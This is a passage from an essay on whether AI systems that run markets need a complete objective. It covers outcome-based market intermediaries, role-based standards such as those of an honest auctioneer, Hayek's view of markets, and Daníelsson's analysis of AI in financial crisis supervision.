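*Market Intermediaries*, by the research group Meaning Alignment Institute, proposes changing what sellers are paid for instead of limiting the AI. An AI would represent many buyers, find out what they hope to get from a product, and pay the seller according to how fully they got it. The institute thinks this could give the makers of AI assistants a reason to improve people's lives instead of keeping them online.

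Some industries already work roughly like this. Airlines pay for engine maintenance by the flight hour, and some health insurers pay doctors for patients' health instead of for each treatment. These contracts work where both sides can measure the result cheaply and neither side knows much more than the other. The institute argues that AI could meet these conditions in many more markets by interviewing people about results that are hard to count.

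In its car-repair example, shops bid a minimum and a maximum price, and confident shops offer a wider range. Suppose one contract pays $500 if the car still runs after six months and $100 if it doesn't, while another pays $350 if it runs and $250 if it doesn't. A shop whose repairs last six months more than half the time earns more on average from the first contract. Customers can therefore infer something about the quality of a shop's repairs from the contract it chooses.

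One reader of the proposal objected that sellers often don't control the result. A gym, for example, can't make its members exercise. If it earns money only when they get fitter, it has to charge more to cover the risk. It may also prefer members who would get fit anyway, so someone recovering from a stroke could struggle to find a gym that would take her.

It also matters who measures the results. The institute would have people report what gives their lives meaning and what has helped. It recognises that repair shops could bribe customers for good reports, and that customers might misreport too. As safeguards, the intermediaries would be audited non-profits that publish their methods and compete for users. But users may prefer an intermediary that gets them low bills over one that measures accurately. Sellers would also learn what makes people give good reports, so Goodhart's law would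 apply to the reports as it does to profit.

The institute planned a trial for the summer of 2025 that would match 200 people with social events and compare their satisfaction with those events to their satisfaction with events they would have chosen alone. The trial would be a useful test of the matching but a weaker test of manipulation, because sellers in a small trial have little to gain from learning how to influence the measure.

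In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) include intermediaries in a wider plan to align both AI and institutions. They want AI systems to distinguish lasting values from passing wishes. They describe a study in which a language model interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should answer difficult personal questions, and people then judged which values were wiser in each situation. In a representative sample, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging, but people may find it easier to accept losing over a chatbot's advice than over how much bread they get. Edelman and colleagues call work on such models of value "still mostly theoretical".

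### What would a good auctioneer do?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each AI to follow standards suited to its role rather than a sum of everybody's preferences. The people the AI affects would negotiate and agree on these standards. For example, an auctioneer shouldn't favour a friend, and a buyer's agent may bargain hard but shouldn't invent a rival quote. The standards would differ between AIs because people use AIs for different things.

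The strongest argument for letting an AI run markets without a complete objective is that people who disagree about what an economy is for can often agree on what an honest auctioneer does. A socialist and a libertarian could both object to an auctioneer who opens the bids early. It is also easier to check whether an auctioneer has followed agreed rules than whether it has maximised social welfare.

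An AI that runs markets wouldn't need to rank every outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational agents don't need a complete ranking, though some decision theorists argue that they do, because an agent with gaps in its ranking can make a series of choices that leaves it worse off. Suppose a planner can't rank plan A, with more bread, against plan B, with cleaner air. It also can't rank B against a version of A that wastes $1 million. It might switch from A to B and then to the wasteful version of A. It can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up, so it would stay with B. But this rule doesn't settle whether to start with A or B, and the planner still has to set some tax rate.

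Roles have gaps too. Nobody has held the job of setting every price in a country, so there are no established standards for doing it well. Where standards do exist, they may reflect who had power when people agreed on them. If shopkeepers write the rules for pricing software without consulting their customers, the software could follow its role perfectly and still overcharge them.

### Does a market have an objective at all?

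Friedrich Hayek thought it was a mistake to look for an economy's objective. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he argued that central planners would need a complete ranking of people's aims, which no society has. He later distinguished a household or a firm, which serves one set of aims, from a market, which lets people with different aims deal with each other. A church and a nightclub can buy bricks from the same yard without anyone deciding which matters more. If bricks become scarce, the price rises and each decides how many it can do without.

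People who work on AI have argued about this online. One side described some of the harm markets do as the result of gaps in an objective that markets systematically optimise. It admitted that it had at first overemphasised this comparison with AI, and added that taxes and regulations can go wrong in the same way as an AI's objective. A critic replied that a market is a group of people trading for their own reasons, with no source code in which anyone could set an objective. On this view, bad results come from situations in which those people can't reach an outcome that would suit them all better.

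The critic has the stronger argument about how to describe markets. Negishi showed that, under ideal conditions, a market acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of people's welfare. But suppose two fishing crews overfish and earn $3,000 each, when they would have earned $5,000 each if both had held back. No positive weights on their incomes make $3,000 each better than $5,000 each, so this market isn't maximising any such sum. The practical advice may be much the same under either description, since a limit on the catch would help both crews.

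Hayek's argument works well for an AI that runs one shop among many. The owner can tell it what she wants, and customers with other aims can go elsewhere. The argument works less well when one system sets the prices. In the electricity example, any price from €60 to €70 would suit everyone who trades, and the choice moves up to €30 between buyers and sellers. In a village market, haggling would settle this without any one person deciding it, but the operator of an algorithm has to choose a rule, even if it is to split the difference. Even Parson's Max, which only corrected prices for side effects, needed a figure for the harm from smoke.

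Hayek could answer that nobody should put an AI in that position. This view is consistent, but it is an argument against having an AI planner, not a way to run one without an objective.

### When people learn the goal only in the crisis

Jon Daníelsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has found that financial crises are a particularly hard case for all these approaches. Financial supervisors check individual banks for fraud and excessive risk, a task with fairly stable rules and many similar cases to learn from. They also try to prevent and contain crises that threaten the whole system. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022) expect AI to do well at the first task and have serious trouble with the second.

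One problem is that an AI has few crises to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) cite a database in which a typical rich country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. At that rate, 20 years of one country's records have only about a 38% chance of containing a crisis. Each crisis also differs from earlier ones in important details. Before 2008, nobody had an overview of the market for the complex mortgage-based investments that later failed. Danielsson and Uthemann add that the law prevented supervisors from combining much of the data that did exist.

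The deeper difficulty is that everyone can agree beforehand to "keep the financial system stable", but that objective doesn't determine which banks to save or who should pay. Ministers, central bankers and the banks themselves decide this together during the crisis, often using information that was secret until then. They sometimes drop goals they had pursued for years. They may also change or suspend laws that would prevent a rescue. Danielsson and Uthemann cite the Swiss government's handling of Credit Suisse as an example.

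Most methods that might work in a shop fail here. A side constraint is little use when ministers are about to suspend the law, and a quantiliser has no stock of ordinary actions to choose from. An assistance game assumes someone already knows the goal, but the ministers don't know it yet. By custom, people expect governments to do whatever it takes, which gives some guidance but doesn't determine who bears the losses.

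Danielsson and Uthemann also based their case on the limits of AI in 2024, which they thought could match patterns but not understand them. That claim has not held up well, and they admit that people find crises hard too. Their argument about objectives doesn't depend on those limits. A much better AI might predict what the ministers would decide, but only elected leaders have the authority to make some people pay for others' losses.

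Keeping AI as an adviser may not be enough to protect that authority. Danielsson and Uthemann expect officials to trust an AI that has been right many times, until its advice becomes the decision in practice. Fast-moving markets also make it harder for officials to decide for themselves. Hadfield and Koh note that automated trading probably worsened the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, faster than any cabinet could meet. VoxEU's *How financial authorities best respond to AI challenges* recommends that authorities prepare ways to intervene at machine speed.

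One compromise is to give the AI a limited objective for the first few hours, such as pausing trade and keeping payments running until people can meet. Supervisors can write that down in advance, and ministers can reverse most of it the next day. But even a pause favors some people over others, because anyone who needs to sell that afternoon to pay wages can't.
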